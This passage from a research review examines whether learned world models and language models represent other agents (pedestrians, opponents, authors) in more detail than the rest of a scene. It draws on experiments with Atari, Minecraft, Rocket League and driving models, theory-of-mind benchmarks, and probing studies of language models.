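Suppose a delivery robot shares the street with the pedestrian and learns a world model from its camera. Training by reconstruction weights her by the number of pixels she covers. Under latent prediction, the encoder can lower its loss by leaving her out if her path is hard to predict. Value equivalence requires the model to represent her only if she might delay the robot, and the model can merge two of her possible destinations if they would delay the robot equally. Rosas and colleagues describe the same kind of merging, but based on observations rather than reward and value.

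### Large backgrounds and small characters

In the action game Hollow Knight, the player fights "bosses", powerful opponents controlled by the computer. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) describes training STORM, a transformer world model with a pixel loss, on these fights. STORM's reconstructions show the background accurately but miss both the player's character and the boss. The two characters get far too little detail given how much they matter for decisions. They even seem to get less than their small share of the pixels, though nobody measured their share of the reducible loss.

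The latent state may represent the boss even when the reconstruction omits it. STORM also learns to predict rewards, and it still produced good play in some of the fights, so its latent state must have contained some information about the boss.

OC-STORM, the researchers' remedy, needs a person to mark the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames. A ready-made segmentation network then finds these objects in every frame and passes a description of each to the world model. The latent state has room for up to 64 bits per object (16 variables with 16 possible values each) and 160 bits for the whole image. In the Atari game Boxing, the marked objects are the two boxers, which can take up to 128 of the 288 bits, or 44%. That is disproportionate to the pixels they occupy, but engineers built it in, as they did with the weighted losses in the driving models.

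With the extra detail about objects, OC-STORM averaged 135% over 26 Atari games, compared with 114% for plain STORM, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. Almost all of the gain came from the 13 games in which the segmentation network could find every important object, where the average rose from 148% to 186%. In the other 13, it rose from 81% to 83%. More room for objects may not fully explain the gain, though. Another version, which gave the world model only the outlines of the same objects, scored 107%, slightly worse than plain STORM. The successful version also passed on details that the network had extracted from the full-resolution image, which the world model otherwise saw at 64 by 64 pixels.

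An earlier study with a robot arm suggests that the pixel loss favors large, visible things, whether or not they are agents. *FOCUS* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2 could reconstruct the arm and the background, but reduced a banana to a yellow spot and left a can almost invisible. The poorly reconstructed objects were inanimate and the arm was the learner's own body, but the arm was also large, and the model received its joint positions as a separate input.

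*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested DreamerV3 in an environment that separates what can be predicted from what can't. A geometric shape appears in front of random video frames. The learner's actions change the shape's form, size and colour, while its position jumps at random at every step. DreamerV3 encoded the position almost perfectly, although knowing it is useless for predicting the next one. After 15 steps of imagination, it no longer represented the form accurately, though it could have predicted the form exactly from the actions. The baseline of reducible prediction loss would favour form over position, and DreamerV3 did the reverse, as one would expect of a model trained partly as a compressor.

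### When little of the frame moves

Dropping the image loss can make things worse. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LeWM trained on a two-dimensional world in which a small disc, the pusher, pushes a few small objects. The model solved 3 of 1,200 trials there, compared with 98% of trials in PushT, a standard task with one large block. Its latent state contained almost no trace of the pusher or the objects. A probe for the pusher's position was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same as always guessing the middle of its range.

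The encoder could discard the pusher and the objects because it produces the targets as well as the inputs. If it leaves out the pusher, consecutive latent states are nearly identical, and a predictor that copies the last one is nearly always right. The pusher and the objects cause nearly all the change between frames, so they would account for most of the reducible loss in a model that predicts pixels, but they accounted for almost none of it in this model's own loss. A share of reducible loss is therefore a meaningful baseline only if researchers fix the loss in advance and don't let the encoder redefine it.

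Strohm and colleagues then varied the objects and the pusher. Under random actions, 0.35% of the frame changed per step. Doubling the objects' radius left this figure almost unchanged, because the pusher still rarely hit them, and the model failed all 400 trials. With lighter objects and a larger, faster pusher, 1.10% of the frame changed and the model solved 10% of trials. When 1.65% changed, it solved 53%. Whether the model kept the moving objects depended on how much of the frame responded to the learner's actions, not on the objects' size. None of the objects moved by itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would keep a pedestrian, who changes the frame regardless of what the learner does.

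Adding an inverse dynamics loss fixed much of the problem. A small network had to infer, from two consecutive latent states, which action the learner had taken between them. Success rose from 0.3% to 35%, and the error for the pusher's position fell to 8.5 pixels. The improvement vanished when Strohm and colleagues shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the frames, so it came from the information about actions rather than from simply adding another loss.

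### What the learner can control

Inverse dynamics favours the learner's own body. Suppose there are four possible actions, so identifying one takes 2 bits. If the movement of the learner's body reveals the action, the rest of the frame can't add any information about it. An opponent who steps aside in response also carries some information about the action, but the model can minimise the loss without it.

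*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) uses inverse dynamics to select which parts of an image reach the world model. The model, an extension of DreamerV3, places an 8-by-8 grid over the frame, dims the squares it does not attend to, and reconstructs only what remains. On a task in which the learner controls a simulated cheetah, the model attended to the legs but not to the torso or the background. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, attention spread across the frame, so the pressure to be selective wasn't enough by itself to pick out the body.

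With random photographs as backgrounds, Islam and Huber's model averaged 490 across six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds it averaged 708, compared with 777 for DreamerV3, and on one of the tasks, making a two-legged walker run, it scored 474, compared with 724. Islam and Huber describe the two models as matching on nearly all the plain tasks, which seems generous. They acknowledge that their method treats what the learner controls as the same as what matters.

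StarWM, the model that Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues propose, shows what happens when the two differ. It also uses attention to decide what enters the part of the model that looks ahead. One signal for this attention is inverse dynamics. The other is a contrastive loss, which makes features of consecutive frames similar and features of frames from different episodes dissimilar. It therefore favours things that stay the same within an episode but differ between episodes. The researchers tested three things that the learner does not directly control, and also trained a version that learns from rewards. (*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.)

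| Thing not under direct control | Background | StarWM | StarWM with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a fixed object (*R*²) | Random frames | 0.80 | no reward in this task |
| | Continuous video | 0.13 | no reward in this task |
| Fixed target for an arm to reach (score) | Random frames | 690 | 657 |
| | Continuous video | 391 | 789 |
| Swinging ball to catch in a cup (score) | Random frames | 98 | 303 |
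| | Continuous video | 114 | 304 |

The model keeps the fixed object and the target when the background is random, because nothing else stays constant during an episode. A continuous video also stays constant, and it displaces them from the model. With either background, the model loses the ball, because the ball keeps moving and the learner doesn't control it directly. This is a serious error for decision-making, because the entire task is to catch the ball.

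Like the ball, an opponent or a pedestrian moves and is outside the learner's control. An objective that favours controllable things could therefore model the learner's own legs in detail and discard the other agents, which would give disproportionate detail to one agent, the learner itself. This is an inference from the result with the ball, as Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues tested only tasks with a single agent. A pedestrian might also be modelled better than the ball if she looked different in every episode, because her appearance would then stay the same within an episode and differ between episodes.

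In the pushing experiment, by contrast, the inverse-dynamics loss restored the objects to the representation as well as the pusher, although the action doesn't determine where the objects are. Strohm and colleagues report this as an observation that their argument didn't predict. One difference is that they added the loss to an encoder that still received the whole frame, while StarWM excludes whatever its attention passes over from the part of the model that predicts the future. Another is that the objects moved only when something pushed them, which ties them to the learner's actions more closely than a pedestrian would be. Favouring what the learner controls seems most likely to remove other agents from the model when it works as a filter and no other loss can restore them.

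### Rewards without accurate predictions

Training on reward at least partly restored the ball, and the score tripled, though it stayed low on a scale that goes up to 1,000. If a world model is judged by the decisions it supports, training on reward and value looks like the right objective almost by definition. But a learner can earn high rewards while its world model predicts badly.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks. Each model predicted its latent state many steps ahead from the actions alone, and the paper measured how closely these predictions matched the latent states that the encoder inferred from the real observations. One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. Given a single image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 scored 865, almost as much as when it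 received the full state directly, but its predictions 30 steps ahead matched the encoder's latent states with an *R*² of only 0.05. With the same inputs, LeWM's predictions reached an *R*² of 0.94, but it scored 195 on the task.

TD-MPC2 has separate networks that estimate reward and value and choose actions, and these apparently made up for the poor predictions. When the researchers removed these networks and planned with the predicted latent states alone, scores on two tasks collapsed for the models trained on images. In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, the accuracy of these predictions was unrelated to the score.

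A learner trained on reward might therefore beat an opponent even if its world model doesn't predict what the opponent will do. The network that chooses actions could store information about the opponent as learned responses to certain positions. Winning is weak evidence that the world model contains an agent model, and a world model that predicts the opponent poorly doesn't show that the learner as a whole has learned nothing about the opponent.

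### How much room planning needs

In the pushing experiment, LeWM's latent state omitted the pusher, even though it had 192 dimensions and the pusher's position takes only two numbers.

Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, measured how much of this room planning uses. They trained a version of LeWM in which the predictor sees only the first *k* dimensions of the latent state but must predict all of the next one. The model learns how to choose *k*. Since the early dimensions are available more often than the later ones, training tends to put the most useful information there. With 192 dimensions available, the results were:

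| Task | Dimensions used, on average | Success | Success of LeWM with all 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 8 | 100% | 88% |
| Pushing a block (PushT) | 53 | 96% | 93% |
| Reaching with an arm | 49 | 86% | 84% |
| Moving a cube | 16 | 79% | 69% |

The models had between 96 and 384 dimensions, and planning used an average of 8 to 55 of them. Part of the benefit seems to come from how training arranges the information, because just narrowing LeWM's latent state to the best width helped less in most cases.

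Achituve and colleagues also built a toy system with four underlying variables, observed through ten partly noisy measurements. A linear probe recovered the variables with an *R*² of 0.98 from an ordinary LeWM with four dimensions, but 0.90 from one with eight. The adaptive model also had eight dimensions, but a probe on its first four reached 0.98.

These experiments don't directly test whether compute-efficient models learn disproportionately detailed models of agents. In most of them, the latent state was much wider than the task required, so the models discarded objects because the objective didn't reward keeping them, not because they lacked space. The experiments compared objectives at a fixed size. They didn't shrink a model step by step and measure whether it lost detail about agents more slowly than about everything else, as the claim predicts. Narrow latent states that work well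 for planning toward a goal also may not be enough to predict everything in the scene, and none of these tasks includes another agent.

### Paddles, balls and bricks

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines the internals of two world models of Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into a 4-by-4 grid of tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. Zhang ran each model on 10,000 frames of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and 10,000 frames of Pong, a simple form of table tennis against a computer opponent. The true positions of the objects came from the console's memory.

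In Breakout, linear probes gave the following *R*² values at the best layer:

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle is the closest thing to an agent here, and both models represent it almost perfectly. But a linear probe can read it just as well from the raw pixels, so by Li and colleagues' standard it doesn't count as learned. The ball does count, because a linear probe on the pixels predicts it less accurately than guessing the average would. The clearest learned representation in these models is therefore of the ball, which has no goals.

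Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found. Shifts along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifts of the same size along the ball's. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. However, shifts of the same size may represent a large change in one quantity and a small change in the other. Larger shifts also changed the predictions more, but that would probably be true of almost any direction, so a comparison with random directions would make the result more convincing.

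In the ablation, Zhang replaced one of the 16 tokens at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The paper concludes that tokens containing objects matter disproportionately. The most important token in Breakout, though, covered part of the score and the bricks. Replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens, although it covers only one sixteenth of the frame. The effect is disproportionate to the token's share of the pixels, but it has nothing to do with agents. That token is also the first in each frame, and its position alone might matter. Neither test compares importance with reducible loss. The bricks matter to a Breakout player's decisions, whereas the printed score only records what has already happened.

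Pong is a better test because its two paddles look alike and only one belongs to the learner. The model should represent the opponent's paddle in more detail than the ball if training favours agents, and the learner's paddle in more detail than either if training favours controllable things. Zhang probed for all three and reports that both models track the ball well, with an *R*² of at least 0.95, but does not compare the ball with the opponent's paddle. Interventions might have shown whether the model treats them differently, but Zhang ran them on Breakout, which has no opponent.

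Even a perfect score for the opponent's paddle would show only that the model tracks the paddle's position. The computer player in Pong roughly follows the ball, so a short rule can predict its moves, and Orseau and colleagues' method would probably classify it as a device. A more informative experiment would change the ball's path in the latent state and check whether the predicted paddle moves to meet the ball. Opponents that plan would make a better test still. The next section covers world models of multiplayer games, some of which include such opponents.

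### The same probe scores, different success

Researchers often use probe scores to judge how good a latent state is. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of LeWM on PushT with different extra losses. The models' *R*² values differed by at most 0.03 in probes for the state, the action and the action needed to reach a goal, but their success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

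The reason is how these models plan. The planner simulates many sequences of actions and chooses the one whose final latent state is closest to the latent state of the goal. A linear probe can read a quantity however weakly the latent state expresses it, because the probe can multiply it by any number. The distance calculation doesn't rescale quantities this way, so weakly expressed ones have little effect on it. Suppose one dimension encodes the lighting on a scale from 0 to 10, and another encodes a pedestrian's position on a scale from 0 to 0.1. A probe recovers both perfectly. But getting the pedestrian's position as wrong as possible adds only 0.01 to the squared distance from the goal, while a lighting error of 0.5 adds 0.25. The planner would therefore choose a plan with only the pedestrian error over one with only the lighting error.

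To measure this, Wang and colleagues ranked 64 random plans by latent distance and by true outcome, then computed how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Plain LeWM scored 0.28. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised agreement to 0.42 and success from 49% to 64%. Adding a loss for predicting the action that leads toward the goal left agreement at 0.41 but raised success to 93%. How well latent distance ranks random plans therefore explains only part of the difference in success.

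The 43-point gap is also specific to short training. It appeared after a single pass through the data, with one training run per version. After ten passes, the best version succeeded in 98.7% of trials, compared with a published figure of 96% for LeWM. On this task, the extra losses mostly sped up learning, which is still an advantage when training compute is limited.

A probe might therefore decode an opponent's position, or even its goal, perfectly from the latent state, even though the planner's choices hardly depend on that opponent. To detect this by intervening on the latent state, a researcher would have to measure how the planner's ranking of its plans changes.

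## How video and multi-agent world models represent other agents

Newer video world models train on footage of real streets and of games whose players are more capable than Pong's computer opponent. Whether representing what other agents want would help such a model's predictions depends on its inputs. Some models receive every player's actions, such as key presses, along with the video. Others receive at most one player's actions and have to predict what everyone else will do.

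Suppose a car reaches a fork and is equally likely to turn left or right. A model that receives the driver's steering loses nothing to this uncertainty. A model without it loses one bit, which it could save by working out where the driver is going. More generally, let *h* be the past frames and the first player's actions, *a* the other players' actions, *g* their goals and *o* the next frame. If goals affect the frame only through actions, then

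$$I(o; g \mid h, a) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(o; g \mid h) \le I(o; a \mid h)$$

where *I*(*x*; *y* | *z*) is the number of bits by which learning *y* reduces uncertainty about *x* for a predictor that already has *z*. Once a model has everyone's actions, their goals add nothing. A model without those actions can gain no more from goals than it would gain from the actions themselves. Researchers could estimate that upper limit by training the same model with and without the other players' actions and comparing the losses. (The equality can fail when something is hidden. If a car swerves toward a ball outside the frame, the swerve is a clue to where the ball is, and using the clue takes some idea of what the driver wants.)

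### Three models that receive everyone's actions

*Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) models Minecraft, a game in which players explore and rebuild a world made of blocks. The researchers recorded 12.64 million frames from 9,240 episodes in which pairs of pre-programmed bots built, mined, fought and travelled together. They further trained an existing single-player model on over 2,000 hours of human play, then extended it to two players. The model generates both players' views from the opening frames and both players' actions. It processes video from both players in shared attention layers, with a learned label for each player.

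A vision-language model scored the generated videos by answering factual questions about them. In one test, a player turns away from the other and then back, so the other player should disappear from view and reappear. Solaris got this right 62.5% of the time. When both players turned away and back, and both views had to be right, it succeeded 37.5% of the time. Two independent successes at 62.5% would occur together 39% of the time, so the drop need not mean that the model forgets players whom nobody is watching. The model did worst, at 20.8%, when one player built a simple structure that had to appear in the other's view. All of these tests concern bodies, blocks and viewpoints, and none depends on what a player wants or believes. Savva and colleagues also report that the players' paths begin to diverge once they are out of each other's sight.

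In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) modelled two-against-two matches of Rocket League, a game in which cars play football. They recorded 10,000 hours of matches in which copies of one bot, Nexto, drove all four cars. Their representation autoencoder compresses each player's video using a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. A 5-billion-parameter model then predicts the next compressed frame of all four views together. The model receives the key presses in the same order as the views, but it has to learn which presses affect which view.

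Hu and colleagues note that the game is nearly deterministic once all four players' actions are known. Inferring the players' goals would therefore add almost nothing to the model's predictions, and the model mainly learns positions well. A car that leaves one view reappears where the other views place it, and attention from a car in one view picks out the same car in the others. Larger models also represent positions more accurately. The error of a linear probe for the ball's position was about a third lower in the 5-billion-parameter model than in the 100-million-parameter one. Comparing how probe error changes with model size for the ball and for the cars would come close to testing whether smaller models lose less detail about agents than about other things, though only for positions.

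*PAWA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also models Minecraft, with up to 16 players at once. Its dataset has 8,162 episodes in which players follow scripts written by AI coding agents. Two linked networks predict each player's ordinary view and a panorama of the player's surroundings. A numerical code for each player helps the model match each view to the right actions.

A multiplayer model can fail by applying one player's actions to another. The model Yang and colleagues tested usually avoided this error, though not always in games with many players. They estimated how far the camera turned in each generated view, then checked which player's actions best explained the turn. The right player's actions did so for 95% of players in two-player games, 98% with four, 92% with eight and 83% with sixteen. The measure is imperfect, since real recordings scored only 86% with sixteen players. A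 faster version of the model scored 73% with sixteen. When the researchers swapped two players' actions, 95% of the views turned as the new actions directed.

MIRA has a related fault. In about forty minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. This is clearest at kickoff, when the bots nearly always boost toward the ball. The model reproduces the boost even when a human player does not boost, so a learned habit of the typical player overrides the human's input. This is a model of an agent in a weak sense, closer to a table of habits than to a representation of a goal.

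### Detail on players and on the rest of the frame

A loss over the whole image gives too little weight to small objects, so Yang and colleagues weighted the regions showing other players five times as heavily as the background in the first stages of training, and up to three times as heavily later. They also favoured clips with other players in view for half of the training data. Any extra detail in how the model represents players would partly reflect these choices, as with the weighted losses in driving models.

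Even so, the model predicts the other player less well than the whole frame. The table gives its LPIPS errors on two-player episodes. LPIPS measures how different two images look, so lower is better. The still copy repeats the first frame.

| Seconds into the prediction | Whole frame, model | Whole frame, still copy | Other player, model | Other player, still copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.292 | 0.418 | 0.373 | 0.506 |
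| 2–5 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.495 | 0.588 |
| 5–9 | 0.456 | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.624 |
| 9–12 | 0.485 | 0.581 | 0.574 | 0.615 |

In the first two seconds, the model's error is 30% below the still copy's for the whole frame and 26% below for the other player. By the end, it is only 17% and 7% below. The model's advantage shrinks faster for the other player, even though it receives all of that player's actions and its training favoured players. The older multiplayer models that Yang and colleagues tested, including Solaris, ended up no better than the still copy on the other player.

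This is the most direct comparison here between error on agents and error on a whole scene, and it is evidence against the idea that agents get the most detail. It isn't decisive, because LPIPS doesn't separate reducible from irreducible error. A small position error can also put a distant figure entirely in the wrong place but hardly changes the image of a hillside.

PAWA keeps track of players who are out of view. When another player came into view after at least a second out of view, PAWA's error on that player was 0.58, compared with 0.65 for both the best rival and the still copy. But the model had received the hidden player's key presses throughout, so it could compute the new position without representing where the player was trying to go.

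### When the model has to supply the actions

When training MIRA, Hu and colleagues also randomly replaced a player's key presses with a marker meaning "absent", so the model had to predict that player's car from the scene alone. In the trained model, a car without commands keeps moving around and contesting the ball. Hu and colleagues describe this as emulating a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and know.

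A car that goes after the ball is better evidence of an agent model than anything MIRA does when it is given all the actions. It shows that the model learnt a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions in each situation. However, the paper reports this as an observation about how the cars play, not a measured test of goals or beliefs, and the training data make a simpler explanation likely. The same bot, Nexto, drove every car and always tried to win, so the model never had to work out which of several goals a player had. Nexto also receives the full internal state of the game and is never wrong about where the ball is, so representing a player's beliefs separately from the facts would not have improved any prediction.

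Both limits would be easy to change. Researchers could train on bots with different aims, stop giving the model one car's actions partway through a match, and check whether the car keeps pursuing the aim it had shown. They could also restrict what a bot can see and check whether the model predicts that the bot will drive to where it last saw the ball.

Single-player versions of MIRA receive one player's actions and must always predict the other three cars. Cars that stay out of view for longer than the model's memory often disappear. Occasionally a car merges into the ball and does not reappear when the ball moves on. In these cases the model keeps the ball and loses the agent, which is the opposite of what one would expect if agents had priority.

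These models could also have shown how much the other players' actions help prediction, but the comparison is unclear. According to the paper's introduction, multiplayer models substantially outperform single-player ones. With equal training budgets, though, the single-player model produced more realistic images of one player's view. The budget was measured in views, so the multiplayer model, which processes four views at once, got fewer training steps. A realistic video can also be inaccurate, for example by showing a car turning the wrong way.

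### Other drivers as part of the scene

Driving world models usually receive the controls of one car, and every other road user is part of the scene. Inferring intentions should therefore help them more than it helps PAWA or Solaris, because no input reveals whether the van ahead is about to pull over. Unlike the bots, real road users also have different destinations and are sometimes mistaken about what is coming.

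The published measurements mostly concern whether road users are present and in the right place. For example, *GeoSCope* (2026) gives a driving model a fixed three-dimensional reference for the static scene, then checks whether this suppresses moving objects by counting the vehicles, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in the generated video. It finds about as many as the underlying models produce without the reference. This test doesn't measure how road users behave, so a model could pass even if its pedestrians moved at random.

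*Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures prediction error on an overhead map of the road. Errors over 30 steps were larger with 250 agents than with 150. They were largest for a version that used only the car's own observations, and smaller when the model received more of the scene. So other road users make the future harder to predict. But the error covers the whole map, and extra observations can help by revealing a hidden car's position as well as its driver's plans, so the result doesn't show how much error comes from misjudged intentions.

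According to *ResWorld* (2026), earlier world models for end-to-end driving devote as much of their modelling to static objects as to moving ones. ResWorld's own world model receives only the differences between successive frames, so it can concentrate on moving objects. Like the weighted losses, this design favours whatever moves, whether or not it is an agent. A pedestrian waiting at a kerb would produce almost no difference between frames, even though her next step may be the most important thing in the scene.

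### Tests of goals and beliefs

In a false-belief test, an object moves while someone isn't looking, and the right prediction is that the person will search in the old place. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) gave an early demonstration that a network trained to predict the behaviour of simulated agents can pass such a test. Training on behaviour alone can therefore produce predictions that depend on an agent's beliefs. But this network could use all its capacity to predict agents, while a model trained on street video also has to predict trees and shopfronts.

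Researchers have adapted other tests from experiments on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests whether a model can work out what an agent is after by watching what it does. As *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) explains, each episode has eight trials that show how an agent behaves, followed by one that may or may not fit. The five sets of tasks cover whether agents:

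- take efficient routes, unless they have shown otherwise
- go on preferring the objects they sought before
- have preferences of their own that don't carry over to other agents
- choose a goal they can reach over one they can't
- take intermediate steps that make a goal reachable

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes an infant study that the first set is based on. Infants watch a small circle go around an obstacle to reach a big circle. When the obstacle is removed, they are surprised if the small circle repeats its detour, but not if it takes the new, direct route. A predictor that had only memorised the path would instead predict the detour.

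*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models* (2025) summarises a 2023 comparison by Stojnić and colleagues. When an object had moved, infants expected an agent to go after the same object as before, while AI models often expected the agent to go to the same place. A model can predict the place by learning a regularity in movement, but to predict the object it has to connect the movement with what the agent was after.

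*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark built from three-dimensional animations. Its four scenarios test goal preferences, efficient action, obstacles that the viewer can't see, and trade-offs between the effort an action takes and its reward. Shu and colleagues compared a neural network based on the theory-of-mind approach with a model that infers goals by reversing a planning process. Their results suggest that human-level performance requires representations of how agents plan, whether learned or built in, along with knowledge of objects and physics. That fits the argument that a planner can be worth its length, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary video predictor would learn one. The results also predate the current generation of large video models.

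### Physics and goals in the same model

If a video predictor learnt physics well before it learnt goals, that would count against the claim that efficient learners favour agents. V-JEPA, a video model that predicts in latent space, is a useful case because researchers can measure its surprise directly. They show it two nearly identical videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and compare the prediction errors:

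$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gives 50%.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) used this method and found that V-JEPA could distinguish possible from impossible events of several kinds without training on the task. V-JEPA models did less well on *IntPhys 2* (2025), which has more complex scenes and more camera movement.

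In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) asked whether a model's surprise occurs where the physics goes wrong. They tested four V-JEPA models, two trained on video from cameras worn by young children and two on millions of ordinary videos. For one of the small models, early in training, they compared the error over the whole frame (the global measure) with the error in the region of the violation (the local measure). Of 150 pairs of videos, the model got 47 right by both measures, 24 only by the local measure, 19 only by the global measure and 60 by neither. Its accuracy was therefore 47% by the local measure and 44% by the global measure, both slightly worse than guessing.

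The large models did better, but unevenly. One of them scored about 68% globally and 73% locally on whether objects continue to exist and move continuously. All four models scored below 50% by both measures on whether a moving object keeps its direction. V-JEPA's grasp of physics therefore depends heavily on the principle being tested, and saying that the model has learnt physics but not yet goals would be too simple.

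Xu and Cai also found examples in which the possible video caused more surprise than the impossible one, perhaps because an object moved only in the possible video. Tests of agents could have the same problem, since a needless detour is longer and more complicated than a straight line and might surprise a model that doesn't represent goals. BIB's proviso about inefficient agents suggests a control. If an agent has always taken needless detours, another detour shouldn't surprise a model that has learnt how that agent behaves, even though the path is just as complicated. Running such trials on V-JEPA, with the error measured around the agent, would allow a direct comparison of how one network handles physics and goals.

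Video generators allow a rougher comparison. *MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them by giving each a starting image and a description of someone's state of mind, without naming any action. For example, if a man believes that an object is in a box, the video should show him opening that box, even if the box is empty. The benchmark has 744 prompts for 372 images, so the same image appears with different states of mind. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts on 92% of a sample, decided whether the person in the video did what the state of mind implied.

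The generators scored between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5 for physical and everyday plausibility, but the person did the right thing in only 11.9% to 59.5% of videos. The two scales aren't comparable, so the rankings are more informative. LTX 2.3 scored 4.5 for plausibility but had the lowest score for intentions, while Veo 3.1 scored 4.0 and had the highest. Across all eleven models, the two scores are almost unrelated (correlation about −0.1). Getting better at generating plausible scenes evidently doesn't bring an equal improvement in predicting what people will do. Some of the failures are milder than they look, because a video also counted as wrong if the person did nothing relevant.

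These prompts state what the person believes or wants, so they test whether a model can predict an action from a mental state, not whether it can infer that state from behaviour. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing inference. Its prompts describe only visible behaviour, such as a man stretching toward a book on a shelf that is too high for him, and leave out what anyone wants and what should happen next. Two of the fifteen tasks, reaching something by a detour and choosing the right tool, directly concern goals. Peng and colleagues tested seven video generators and found a clear gap between how plausible the videos looked and how well they followed the social logic of the scene. Because the cues are given as text, a failure could come from misreading the prompt as well as from a poor model of people.

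Li, Liu and colleagues also found a consistent error that they call "omniscient bias". The generated people often act on the true state of the scene when they should act on a false belief, for instance by going straight to an object whose location they couldn't know. An efficient predictor might well make this error. It already represents where the object is, and in most footage people are right about where things are, so using the true location for everyone needs no extra capacity and is seldom wrong. Suppose that a false belief matters in one clip out of 500, and that representing it saves 2 bits when it does. The average saving is 0.004 bits per clip, and representing almost any regularity in the background could save more bits for the same capacity. Beliefs would be more worth representing in footage where people often step out from blind corners or behind parked vans without seeing what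 is coming.

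## What language models represent about minds

Text differs from street video, where false beliefs rarely matter for prediction, because somebody chose nearly every word of it. An author's goals, knowledge and skill are therefore hidden causes of the whole dataset. The simplest baseline compares the share of capacity a model devotes to agents with the agents' share of the raw input. In text, the authors' share of the input is close to 100%, so the share of capacity devoted to them could never exceed it. The question for text therefore has to be whether modelling authors, and the people they write about, reduces loss more than using the same capacity for grammar, facts or places.

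Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out the case for expecting models of authors. An author with beliefs *B* and desires *D* forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$

A language model trains only on text. Andreas argues that, when predicting the next word, it sometimes infers partial and approximate versions of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then shape its predictions. This doesn't mean that the model as a whole believes or wants anything, since a model trained on writers who disagree has no single set of beliefs to express.

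Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles lists ten propositions that its author believes, but is not labeled with the kind of author who wrote it. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on these articles. A linear probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token. Starting the network from the average state for one kind of author made it write like that kind 89% of the time.

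If the two sets don't overlap and each token is one proposition, the best possible accuracy is about 98%. After five propositions, a reader could mistake only authors who believe everything but happen to have drawn all five from one set. One in 16 of them does this, or 2% of all authors. Under the same assumptions, a predictor that ignores the author needs 10 bits per article to specify which set each proposition comes from, while one that infers the author needs fewer than 5 on average. Recording the kind of author takes only 1.6 bits, and inferring it saves more than 5 bits per article on average.

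Real text contains far more to predict, and the evidence from real models is less direct. Andreas cites the review-writing network with a sentiment neuron, whose value matched reviewers' positive or negative ratings 92% of the time, although the ratings were not in the training data. His example for desires uses questions that people online often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. These results are consistent with the model inferring what the author is trying to do, but a model could also produce them by continuing in the style of the prompt.

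On beliefs, Andreas cites a 2021 study in which probes read the state of objects in text adventures and laboratory instructions, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy. This is primarily a model of the objects, and researchers need stories in which a person is wrong about them to distinguish it from a model of that person's beliefs.

### Two points of view in one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used such stories to probe Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about which milk the pitcher contains and recorded the output of every attention head (a component that moves information between words) at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether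 the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

Probes for the all-knowing view were accurate on many attention heads in all but the first layers. Probes for Noor's view did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model's representations favour the all-knowing view.

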